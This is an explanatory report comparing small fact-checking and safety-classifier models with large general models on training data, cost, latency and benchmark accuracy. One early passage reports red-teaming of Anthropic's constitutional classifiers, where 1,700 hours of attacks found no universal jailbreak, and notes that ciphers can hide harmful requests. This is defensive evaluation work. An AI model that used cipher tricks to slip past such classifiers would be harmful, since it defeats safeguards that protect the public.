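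*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compares probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. Each was trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. To handle long prompts, one probe kept a running average of the token scores and took its highest value. For another, the researchers added a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and the probe read the activations at the last token. Both did better than a classifier that needs about 2% of the assistant's computing and worse than one that needs about 9%. A probe that averaged all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6%.

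Cunningham and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the assistant's model as a checker, leaving the assistant unchanged. This performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much computing as the assistant. The retrained layer uses the useful numbers that the large model has already produced from the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the extra computing at roughly 4%, but only as an illustration, because the real figure depends on confidential details of the model.

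Nobody in that study had tried specifically to defeat the probes. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were variations on a fixed set of dangerous questions, and another 2,500 came from people trying to get past other classifiers. A later Anthropic system combines probes with separate classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks produced no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The attackers faced the whole system, so this result does not show how well a probe alone would resist attack. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* says the system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the previous one.

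Both probe studies used probes to detect dangerous requests. Neither tested whether a probe can detect when a reply goes beyond its source document, which is the check the airline needs.

### How MiniCheck's training data was made

Encoders and generative checkers both need thousands of labelled examples. For grounded fact-checking, each example consists of a document, a claim and a label. Real errors are expensive to label, and researchers mostly reserve their existing labelled sets for testing. MiniCheck therefore used language models to create examples whose correct labels follow from how they were made.

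Suppose the claim is "The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers, who can apply by email." *MiniCheck* describes five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts. Here there are two: the airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and they can apply by email.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together. For the reduced fares, these might be "Passengers travelling to a relative's funeral qualify for Fare K" and "Fare K costs less than the standard fare."
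3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words but does not state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. Without the sentence about the price of Fare K, the document no longer shows that bereaved passengers pay less. GPT-4 checks that the remaining sentence and the other facts do not make up for the gap, and the example becomes an unsupported one.
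5. The facts are recombined into smaller claims. The document from step 4 still supports the claim that passengers can apply by email, so this pair becomes another supported example. A claim with four facts yields 15 combinations.

The same claim now appears with two almost identical documents, only one of which supports it. A model that only matches words would get one of them wrong. To get both right, a model has to check each fact and connect sentences.

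Documents written this way may not resemble real ones, so MiniCheck also started with documents written by people and generated claims from them. It divided each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence. It then removed one sentence at a time from a part and checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. It also compared each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes repeat the same information in different words.

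These two methods produced MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic examples. Another 21,000 examples came from ANLI, an entailment dataset, and were ones that earlier models had got wrong. ANLI also supplies contradictions, which the synthetic data mostly lacks. Removing a sentence from a document can leave a claim unsupported, but it doesn't make the document contradict the claim, as Air Canada's page contradicted its chatbot.

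The choice of training examples made a large difference. MiniCheck's best version, trained on 35,000 examples, reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on one benchmark. The same base model reached 61.4% when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples. An older checker with 11 billion parameters and 1.7 million training examples reached only 61.0%, so a larger model and more examples did not make up for unsuitable data. MiniCheck's developers assembled the benchmark themselves, although people labelled its claims, most of which came from real model outputs.

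Training data made this way can distort the scores. In the synthetic examples, 42% of the claims from the first method and 65% from the second are unsupported, compared with 1% to 2% of the airline's replies, so a score of 0.5 probably does not mean that half of the replies with that score are unsupported. *MiniCheck* notes that most fact-checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold affects few verdicts. The airline wants to flag any reply with more than a 2.4% chance of being unsupported, and would have to test on its own labelled replies whether any threshold achieves this.

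### Training a checker to explain its verdict

MiniCheck trains a model only to give the right verdict. Si and colleagues wanted FaithLens to give useful reasons as well, but the existing datasets gave verdicts without reasons. So they took pairs of documents and claims from those datasets and had a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each pair.

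Three filters then removed unsuitable examples:

- **Correct verdict.** If the large model's verdict differed from the dataset's label, they discarded the example, since its explanation would defend the wrong answer.
- **Useful explanation.** They kept an explanation only if it made the untrained 8-billion-parameter model more confident of the correct label than the reasoning alone did.
- **Variety.** They grouped similar examples, took a central one from each group, and kept a new example only if showing it to the model made the correct answer more likely for at least half of these central ones.

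The check on verdicts discards the large model's mistakes, most of which are on difficult cases, so too many of the remaining examples are easy. The variety filter partly corrects this imbalance.

After fine-tuning the model on what remained, Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely. The model wrote several answers for each claim, and each answer could earn one point for the correct verdict, one for the required format and one for a helpful explanation. An explanation counted as helpful if an untrained Llama model gave the correct verdict after being shown the explanation, the document and the claim.

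This method needs no human judges, but it can reward explanations that don't identify the exact problem. An explanation consisting only of "the document does not support this claim" could lead the Llama model to the correct verdict and so earn the reward. An operator who needs to know which sentence is unsupported, as the airline does, should check some explanations by hand.

### Learning from a larger model

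Training a small model on the verdicts or explanations of a larger one is called distillation. FaithLens was distilled from DeepSeek's model, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their small safety classifiers to imitate an 8-billion-parameter guard. Developers usually collect texts like those the small model will check, have the large model (the teacher) label them, discard doubtful labels, and fine-tune the small model (the student) on the rest. This is much cheaper than paying people to label everything. MiniCheck's method differs because GPT-4 mostly wrote examples to specification, so fewer of the labels depend on GPT-4's judgement.

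A student model trained on a teacher model's verdicts also learns the teacher's definitions. Claude models generated Anthropic's training prompts about biological weapons, following a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the forbidden content included teaching the assistant new ciphers, since attackers can use a cipher to hide a request. A classifier trained on these prompts may flag someone who wants to invent a secret code for a children's game. That rule may be right for Anthropic, but a company that reused the data would also adopt it.

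OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as a teacher for only part of GLiGuard's training. It assigned the labels for harm categories and jailbreak strategies, while the labels for safe and unsafe texts came from an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain. Zaratiana and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1's labels are less reliable. These labels still affect what GLiGuard flags, because by default a harm category can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe". If GPT-4.1 put harmless medical questions in a harm category, GLiGuard could learn to flag them, even where the safe-or-unsafe labels were correct.

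Na tested how much wrong labels matter by flipping some of LeanGuard's training labels at random. F1 fell from 83.04 to 82.16 with 10% of the labels wrong, and to 80.56 with 30% wrong. Small models can evidently tolerate many random labeling mistakes, since the correct labels on similar texts outweigh them.

A teacher's mistakes are rarely random, however. If it labels nearly every question about medicine doses as harmful, the student learns this as a rule, and more labels from the same teacher reinforce it. Si and colleagues could remove many of their teacher's mistakes because the datasets already had labels to compare with. An operator without such labels should have people check a sample, with extra examples from topics where the teacher might be too strict or too lenient. People should also label the test set, because a student that copies its teacher's mistakes will look accurate when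 tested against that teacher's labels.

### What a new policy requires

A company that bars its assistant from discussing medicine doses may later decide to allow it. The work needed to update the checker depends on the kind of checker.

When the policy changes, an encoder with fixed labels needs retraining on new examples, though it may not need many. LeanGuard scored 81.43 when trained on about 32,000 examples, a quarter of its training data. A guard that writes its reasoning also needs new reasoning texts for training, because the old ones are based on the old policy.

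An operator can drop a task or label from GLiGuard's input without retraining the model. It is less certain that the model can apply a new category it was not trained on, because Zaratiana and colleagues have not yet tested it widely on other sets of labels.

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a similar family of encoders, confusingly also called GLiGuard. One version processes the labels separately from the text, so the operator can process them once and store the results. This suits a service whose customers each have their own policy. This version averaged an F1 of 74.3 on safety tests, while a version that reads labels and text together averaged 73.8, so the separation did not appear to reduce accuracy. Both were much weaker on replies in several languages, scoring about 50, compared with 79 for the best 8-billion-parameter guard.

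Some generative guards, such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy in their prompt, so an operator can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the guard. The operator still has to test whether the guard follows the new policy, since its training may bias it towards the old rules.

A probe needs newly labelled prompts, but training it takes little compute. It also needs retraining when the provider replaces the assistant model, even if the policy stays the same, because the new model has different activations.

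Grounded fact-checkers avoid most of this work. If the airline changes its refund rules, it only has to give the checker the new page. The airline would have to retrain or replace the checker only if it changed what counts as support, for example by no longer accepting conclusions that require arithmetic.

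## What a check costs in money and time

The estimate that a small checker is 400 times cheaper than a general model comes from *MiniCheck* and rests on one comparison from early 2024. The 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck checked about 13,000 pairs of documents and claims on one graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. The run took about 18 minutes and cost $0.24 at $0.80 an hour, the rent that the cloud company Lambda charged for that chip. OpenAI's fees for checking the same pairs with GPT-4 were $107, about 446 times as much.

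The ratio depends heavily on the general model. On the same test, GPT-3.5 cost $4.75, 20 times as much as MiniCheck, and Claude 3 Opus cost $165, nearly 700 times as much. The older dedicated checker with 11 billion parameters needed two GPUs and cost $7.39, more than GPT-3.5.

Si and colleagues made a similar comparison for FaithLens with newer general models, again at $0.80 per GPU-hour:

| Model | Cost of about 1,200 checks | Compared with FaithLens |
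|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | $0.10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | $0.80 | 8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | $1.20 | 12 times |
| GPT-4o | $7.30 | 73 times |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.30 | 153 times |
| o1 | $140.60 | 1,406 times |

Si and colleagues rounded their costs to the nearest ten cents, so FaithLens may have cost anything from $0.05 to $0.15. GPT-5.2 could therefore have cost anywhere from 100 to 300 times as much. DeepSeek-V3.2 and o1 are both large models that can reason at length, yet one cost over 100 times as much as the other. Much of the saving in such tables thus depends on what the general model's provider charges.

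### How many checks pay for a GPU

Both studies counted only the time the GPU was working. A company with a live assistant has to keep a GPU running all day, even when nobody is asking questions. At $0.80 an hour, a 730-hour month costs $584. Dividing $584 by the general model's price per check gives the break-even volume, the number of monthly checks above which the GPU is cheaper.

GPT-5.2 cost about $0.0128 per check in the FaithLens comparison, so the GPU is cheaper above about 46,000 checks a month, or 1,500 a day. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning cost $0.001 per check, which raises the break-even point to 584,000 checks a month, or 19,000 a day.

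One GPU can handle far more than these volumes. FaithLens did its 1,200 checks in about seven and a half minutes, or 2.7 per second, which comes to 7 million a month. At 584,000 checks a month, the GPU would be idle more than 90% of the time.

Traffic is uneven, though. The airline's 100,000 daily replies average 1.2 per second, but if the busiest minutes bring five times as many, it needs three GPUs for FaithLens, at $1,752 a month. MiniCheck runs about 12 checks per second, so it would still need only one. With a general model, the provider handles the peaks and the customer doesn't pay for idle capacity.

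### The same calculation at 2026 prices

General models have become much cheaper since these comparisons. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists classifying customer interactions among the jobs that can become economical to run broadly. In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash, the company's cheaper model, at $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens, with both prices doubling during weekday peak hours.

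To turn these into a price per check, assume 1,000 input tokens. The pairs in MiniCheck's test average about 600 words, or roughly 800 tokens, which leaves 200 for instructions. Assume also that the model writes 10 tokens if it returns only a verdict and 300 if it reasons first. The break-even volumes below are for one GPU at $584 a month:

| General model | 1,000 checks, verdict only | Monthly break-even | 1,000 checks with reasoning | Monthly break-even |
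|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.21 | 2.8 million | $0.56 | 1.0 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.23 | 2.6 million | $0.42 | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak | $0.45 | 1.3 million | $0.84 | 700,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.12 | 275,000 | $5.60 | 104,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.30 | 110,000 | $14.00 | 42,000 |

The GPU rent of $0.80 an hour dates from early 2024, so an operator should replace it with a current quotation. The break-even number of checks is proportional to the rent, so it doubles for a GPU at $1.60 an hour.

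MiniCheck cost about two cents per 1,000 checks on a busy GPU. Luna's verdict-only price is about 11 times that, not 400 times. With 3 million replies a month and one check for each, the airline would pay $38,250 at GPT-5.2's rate and about $640 for verdicts from Luna. One GPU would cost $584, only slightly less than Luna, and three would cost more than Luna.

When the general model is cheap, a small checker also saves less per check, so fewer extra mistakes are enough to cancel the saving. In the airline example, each additional percentage point of false alarms costs $0.0049 per reply. FaithLens saves about $0.0005 per check compared with Luna when Luna writes out its reasoning, so a false-alarm rate a tenth of a point higher would cancel the saving.

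OpenAI's Auto-review checks risky actions by the company's agents before they happen. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, the company was moving Auto-review from GPT-5.4 to Luna, a cheaper general model, and expected the change to cut the checker's cost to about a tenth.

List prices can also go up. In May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. By September, its output price had more than doubled off-peak and nearly quintupled at peak times. A company that runs its own checker avoids such increases, though its GPU rent may rise too.

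### Arranging the input to save money

An operator can often pay less than the table shows. Providers give a large discount on input that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt, because their servers can reuse stored calculations. DeepSeek charges $0.007 per million tokens for such input off-peak, instead of $0.22.

This suits the airline, which checks many replies against the same refund page. If it puts the reply after the instructions and the page, perhaps 950 of the 1,000 tokens qualify for the discount. A thousand verdicts then cost about 2.4 cents, slightly more than with MiniCheck on a fully busy GPU. An encoder cannot reuse its calculations this way, because the numbers it computes for each word of the page also depend on the reply.

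A general model can also check several sentences in one call. *MiniCheck* tested this by giving GPT-4 a document and an entire summary and asking for a verdict on every sentence. This reduced the cost on two sets of dialogue summaries from $16.70 to $6.72 and changed balanced accuracy by less than one point. The method works only if the sentences share a document, so it saves little when software retrieves separate evidence for each sentence.

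Other preparation makes checks more expensive. Having GPT-4 split the claims into single facts raised the cost of the full test from $107 to $212. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own raised it from $107 to $161. Neither step improved GPT-4's average accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

A small checker may also need a larger model to prepare its input. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which uses a generative model with 7 to 9 billion parameters to split each reply into claims. An encoder with 435 million parameters then compares each claim with the whole source and with the source divided into 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which takes up to 31 passes per claim. A reply with ten claims can therefore take 310 passes, in addition to the work of splitting the reply.

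Oukelmoun and colleagues still consider splitting to be the expensive step, because the generative model has to write its output token by token. The encoder takes up less than 1 GB of memory and runs alongside the larger model on one consumer GPU. A company that already has a GPU with spare capacity could add such an encoder for almost no extra rent, which would make the break-even volume much lower.

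### Paying people to run the checker

The published comparisons also leave out labour. Somebody has to install the checker, keep it running and replace it when it no longer works well. If an engineer spends two days a month on this at $100 an hour, that adds $1,600, nearly three times the GPU's rent. This brings the total fixed cost to $2,184 a month and raises the break-even to 171,000 checks a month against GPT-5.2 and 2.2 million against DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. Against verdicts from Luna, it is about 10 million, over three times the airline's volume.

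Labelled examples also cost money. The people who reviewed a sample of MiniCheck's training data took about 100 seconds per example. At that speed, having three people label 1,000 examples takes 83 hours of work, or $2,500 at $30 an hour. An operator needs labelled examples to test either kind of model, but only a dedicated checker may need thousands more for training, and new ones again when the policy changes.

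Downloading a trained checker avoids most of the training cost. Both kinds of model need monitoring, because users' questions change and a provider may update or withdraw a general model. The $1,600 figure is therefore too high if the engineer would spend part of those two days on the general model anyway.

These fixed costs hardly grow with volume. A company with 100 million checks a month would pay about $21,000 for verdicts from Luna, while several GPUs and an engineer would cost less. The company could also reduce the bill by sending only some items to the general model.

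### When the evidence has to be found

The airline already has the page that its assistant should follow, but a company that checks news articles has to pay to search for evidence first, and using a cheaper model doesn't lower that price.

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write misleading articles and checked them with an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. Checking an article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 17.9 cents on average. The agent made between four and five web searches per article at 2.5 cents each, which came to 11.5 cents, and the checking model's tokens cost the other 6.4 cents. Even a free checking model would therefore have saved at most 36%. For articles by the other six models, tokens made up between 33% and 39% of the cost.

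A dedicated checker would probably save less than that. The 6.4 cents covered the agent's work in deciding what to search for, reading the results and reaching a verdict. A grounded fact-checker can only compare a claim with the evidence, so the operator would still need a general model for the rest.

Huang and colleagues estimated these costs, using the length of the agent's transcripts to work out the number of tokens and one search company's list price for the searches. If each search cost half a cent, the same article would cost about 8.7 cents to check, and the model's share of the cost would rise to 74%. An operator that searches its own documents pays no fee per search, so the choice of model affects its costs more.

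### How long a check takes

A checker can be cheap and still too slow for a live conversation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed several guard models on safety tests, processing eight inputs at a time:

| Guard model | Parameters | Tokens written | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 3 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 3 | 62 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 12 | 33 ms |
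| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 12 | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 12 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion | 279 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 284 | 622 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 285 | 792 ms |

The largest Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but took less than twice as long per check. Written reasoning affected the time much more than model size did. The smallest GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, took nearly seven times as long as Llama Guard 4, a model with about 12 times as many parameters.

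Written reasoning is slow because the GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory for each token the model writes. A model with 8 billion parameters typically fills 16 GB. A GPU that reads 800 GB per second needs 20 milliseconds to read that much, so 285 tokens take at least 5.7 seconds.

Operators reduce the cost by batching, or processing several inputs together, so that the GPU reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch. With eight inputs, the 5.7 seconds produce eight verdicts, or one per 0.7 seconds of GPU time, but each user still waits the full 5.7 seconds.

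The times in the table are probably a batch's total time divided by eight. Multiplying Qwen3Guard's 64 milliseconds by eight gives about half a second, close to the 426 to 486 milliseconds that Zaratiana and colleagues measured for models of the same size. If the times were divided this way, the largest GuardReasoner takes over six seconds to give a verdict and fails the airline's one-second limit, even though its time in the table is 792 milliseconds.

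Batching also needs enough traffic. At the airline's average of 1.2 replies per second, the first reply in a batch of eight would wait about six seconds for the other seven. Some software avoids this wait by starting each check immediately and adding new checks to those already running, but in quiet periods the GPU handles only one or two at a time, so each check costs more.

### Explanations without the delay

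An operator who needs reasons can have the guard give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. Liu and colleagues timed two 8-billion-parameter guards, ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard-Reason. Both returned a verdict in under 40 milliseconds, and their explanations took another 1,453 and 1,159 milliseconds, respectively.

Only flagged items need an explanation. If a checker flags about 6% of items, as in the earlier example with a 5% false-positive rate, YuFeng-XGuard's explanations add about 70 milliseconds per item on average. The airline could hold back a flagged reply within its time limit and have the explanation ready when a reviewer opened the case.

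However, an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot improve it. Liu and colleagues built the guard model REALGUARD to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. Before giving its verdict, the model feeds its internal state back into itself as new input instead of generating words. The 8-billion-parameter version does this fewer than two times per input on average and takes 57 milliseconds. If someone asks for a reason, a separate 1-billion-parameter model writes one in about 245 milliseconds more. Liu and colleagues include a case in which a fluent explanation defends a wrong verdict, so a reviewer still has to read the reply itself.

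### Before, during or after the answer

How much a check delays the user depends on when it runs. A safety check on the user's message can start at the same time as the assistant. If it finishes before the assistant's first words are ready, it adds no delay. Whenever the check stops the assistant, the company pays for a little unnecessary computing. A grounded check can't start this early because it needs the assistant's reply.

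Checking the finished reply is simplest, but it prevents streaming, in which users read the text while the assistant is still writing it. If a 300-token reply takes six seconds to write and half a second to check, the user sees nothing for six and a half seconds.

The software can instead check each sentence once it is complete and show it if it passes. At 50 tokens per second, a 25-token sentence takes half a second to write. A checker that needs 0.4 seconds per sentence can keep up, and the text appears slightly late. One that needs six seconds falls further behind with every sentence, unless the operator runs several copies.

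Checking each sentence as a reply streams takes 12 checks for a reply of 12 sentences, while one check of the finished reply might have been enough. The guard model should see all the text so far each time, because a sentence can seem harmless until a later one completes dangerous instructions. Even so, the user may already have read the first half of those instructions by the time the later sentence is checked.

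If the check runs after the user has received the reply, its speed hardly matters. The operator can check thousands of replies in large batches, or send them to DeepSeek outside peak hours at half the price. Checking afterwards is enough to measure how often an assistant goes wrong. It cannot stop a user from reading dangerous instructions, but an airline that finds a wrong answer about refunds the same evening may still be able to correct it before the customer travels.

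## How often small and large models err in fact-checking

On ordinary claims, the best small fact-checkers make about as many mistakes as large general models, or slightly more. They make clearly more mistakes when a claim takes several steps of reasoning to check. Small differences between models mean little because the test sets contain wrong labels and the usual summary scores don't show how many false alarms each model raises.

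### The 2024 comparison

To compare MiniCheck with large models, its developers combined ten existing datasets of human-labelled claims into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote in summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings, or in answers to questions. One dataset, WiCE, pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the pages they cite.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over all the datasets. *MiniCheck* reported 74.7% for its own 770-million-parameter model and 75.3% for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus scored 74.1%, and AlignScore, the best earlier small checker, scored 70.4%. The MiniCheck model scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 on sentences from search engines' answers but 8 points lower on WiCE.

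A checker with a balanced accuracy of 75% might miss a quarter of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag a quarter of the supported ones. The airline requires at least 90% recall and at most 2.4% false positives, which means a balanced accuracy of at least 93.8%. Neither model reached that on any of the ten datasets.

### The leaderboard in 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has an eleventh dataset and a public leaderboard. *GauntletScore*, by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), lists the leaderboard's top entries as of 15 November 2026. The top five are decision models, a recent kind of model that answers closed questions with a probability instead of text. The best, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5% and has 27 billion parameters, far more than a typical dedicated checker. A 9-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%.

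| Source of the claims | MiniCheck, 770 million (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max, 27 billion (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | 69.9 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Search engines' answers (ClaimVerify) | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Wikipedia (WiCE) | 72.2 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Average of the ten original datasets | 74.7 | 75.3 | about 78 |

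In more than two years, the best average on the original datasets has risen by only about three points. Scores on ExpertQA have barely changed, and on news summaries the 2026 leader does worse than MiniCheck did.

Hobbs and Hinson work for Genstrata, which combines several models into one checking system. They also tested one of these models alone, an unnamed general frontier model. It scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims, practically the same as nimble-v4-max on the full test. Even on the full test, the margin of error for their own system was about one point either way. They also cite *Jev-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study by Do Rosario and Atef, in which a decision model and a frontier model were statistically tied on 495 claims but made different mistakes.

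### Wrong labels in the tests

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined how much such results depend on wrong labels. They took claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others: SciFact, which contains scientific claims; HoVer, whose claims combine facts from up to four Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, whose claims are about tables, financial data and other complex material.

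They first removed claims that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 claims, about half of them labelled as supported. The search for wrong labels then had three steps:

1. Four general models checked every claim. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
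2. Another model, acting as a judge, examined the reasoning behind these disagreements and kept 344 claims for which the reasoning looked complete, coherent and sound.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these claims with the model's reasoning, which took about four minutes per claim.

The researchers concluded that 117 of the 1,749 claims (6.7%) had the wrong label and that 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases, the general model was wrong. One ambiguous claim referred to a football club as the "Red Devils", but its document used only the name "United". Readers might accept the claim only if they know Manchester United's nickname. About 10% of the ambiguous claims depended on rounding, such as a claim with the number 1,000 when the document has 1,000.3.

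Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. They called the result ClearFacts and used it to compare eight general models with MiniCheck-7B, a later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. The five best models were:

| Model | Macro-F1 before correction | Rank | Macro-F1 after correction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
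| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

On the original labels, MiniCheck-7B appeared slightly better than o1. After the corrections, it was 4 points worse.

The method may have favoured the general models. The researchers reviewed a label only if a general model disagreed with it, so they would have missed any wrong label that MiniCheck-7B alone contradicted. They also read the general model's argument before judging the label themselves. To reduce the bias, they did not rank the four models that had helped find the errors, and they changed a label only if both readers agreed. The drop from second to fifth place is still less certain than the finding that many labels were wrong.

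Most of the doubtful labels were on claims marked as unsupported. Of the 47 such claims from AggreFact-CNN, only 21 remained after the review, and of the 50 from ExpertQA, 29 remained. This may be why progress on these datasets looks so slow, since a model that correctly accepts a supported claim loses points if the label is wrong. Seo and colleagues warn that their percentages apply only to their filtered sample. Even so, with this many wrong labels, a lead of one or two points on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

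### Giving the general model solved examples

Most comparisons, including the one in *MiniCheck*, gave the general models instructions but no solved examples. Seo and colleagues added nine examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting), three each of supported, unsupported and contradicted claims. This improved all but one of the 12 general models they tried. Judging by the detailed results, the exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores rose from 85.4 to 88.7 for o1, from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o, and from 67.2 to 73.9 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. With examples, o1 scored 7.5 points higher than MiniCheck-7B.

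The choice of examples made little difference. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets written in the same way. The examples make each prompt longer, but the discount for repeated input applies to them.

The examples also made the models stricter about doubtful claims. The share of ambiguous claims, those that depended on wording, context or background knowledge, that o1 accepted fell from more than 80% without examples to between 53% and 60% with them. An operator can therefore use examples to show a general model how to treat borderline cases, such as rounded numbers. A small checker that takes no instructions would need retraining or a different threshold.

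### FaithLens and GPT-5.2

In December 2025, Si and colleagues reported that their 8-billion-parameter checker, FaithLens, had overtaken the large models. They used about 1,200 claims from the corrected LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer:

| Model | Macro-F1, averaged over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.7 |
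| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model FaithLens started from | 56.3 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 perform about equally well. The 0.3-point difference is about four claims, and chance alone can move a score on a test of this size by about two points in either direction. Si and colleagues tested their own model and gave the general models no solved examples. GPT-5.2 would be about three points ahead if examples helped it as much as they helped o1.

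FaithLens's lead of nearly 6 points over MiniCheck-7B may also be overstated. Si and colleagues copied the scores of several older models from Seo and colleagues' paper, but the copied scores are lower than those in the paper's appendix for the corrected data. In the appendix, MiniCheck-7B averages about 85 over the same 12 datasets, and o1 with solved examples averages about 90. By those scores, FaithLens would be about one point ahead of MiniCheck-7B and about four behind o1. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from separate tests.

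*InFi-Check* (2026) reports six scores for MiniCheck that match those in the FaithLens paper to the decimal. They were probably copied from that paper, in which case they don't independently confirm the lower figures for MiniCheck.

### Claims that take several steps

A single average also hides large differences between types of claim. Seo and colleagues divided the claims in ClearFacts into four groups and gave these macro-F1 scores:

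| Claims | MiniCheck-7B | ClearCheck (8 billion) | o1 with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims (LLM-AggreFact) | 82.0 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 89.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Facts from several articles (HoVer) | 74.9 | 81.0 | 85.3 |
| Tables and other complex material (CoverBench) | 59.3 | 66.0 | 75.1 |

MiniCheck-7B was 3.4 points behind o1 on ordinary claims, but 10.4 behind on HoVer and 15.8 on CoverBench. The paper's appendix gives higher scores for the same groups, with gaps of 4.2, 11.1 and 18.5 points. The appendix scores fit the models' overall scores better.

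The researchers developed ClearCheck to try to close these gaps. They wrote a program that took a fact from one Wikipedia article, generated a question about it and found the answer in another article. The program then turned the chain of facts into a claim that a checker could verify only by reading several articles. To create unsupported claims, it removed some of the articles or changed a detail.

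The researchers added about 25,000 of these examples to 57,000 ordinary ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. It scored 81.0 on HoVer and 66.0 on CoverBench, compared with 75.6 and 58.5 for the same model trained on the ordinary examples alone. The extra training closed just over half of the gap to o1 on HoVer and just under half on CoverBench, without making the model worse on ordinary claims.

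HoVer may have been an easier test, because its claims also combine facts from Wikipedia. ClearCheck's base model also accounts for part of its lead over MiniCheck-7B. When Seo and colleagues used the same base model as MiniCheck-7B, their method scored between 81.9 and 82.8 overall, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck-7B.

ClearCheck can write out its reasoning or give its verdict directly, and it scored 83.8 overall either way. Na had also found no gain from reasoning in short safety judgements, but expected it to help with verdicts that take several steps. Even there, ClearCheck gained almost nothing from reasoning, doing slightly better on HoVer and slightly worse on CoverBench. But ClearCheck was trained on both kinds of answer, so the reasoning examples may have improved its direct verdicts too.

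FaithLens, which was also trained on multi-step claims, scored 82.9 on HoVer, the same as GPT-5.2. This suggests that a small model can learn to combine facts from several documents. Si and colleagues did not report a score on CoverBench, where the earlier small checkers were weakest, so FaithLens may still be much worse than a large model at checking claims about tables.

### Splitting sentences into facts

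An operator can check whole sentences or first split them into single facts. Splitting seems sensible because a checker may find evidence for half of a sentence and accept all of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this error among claims that its system had not split.

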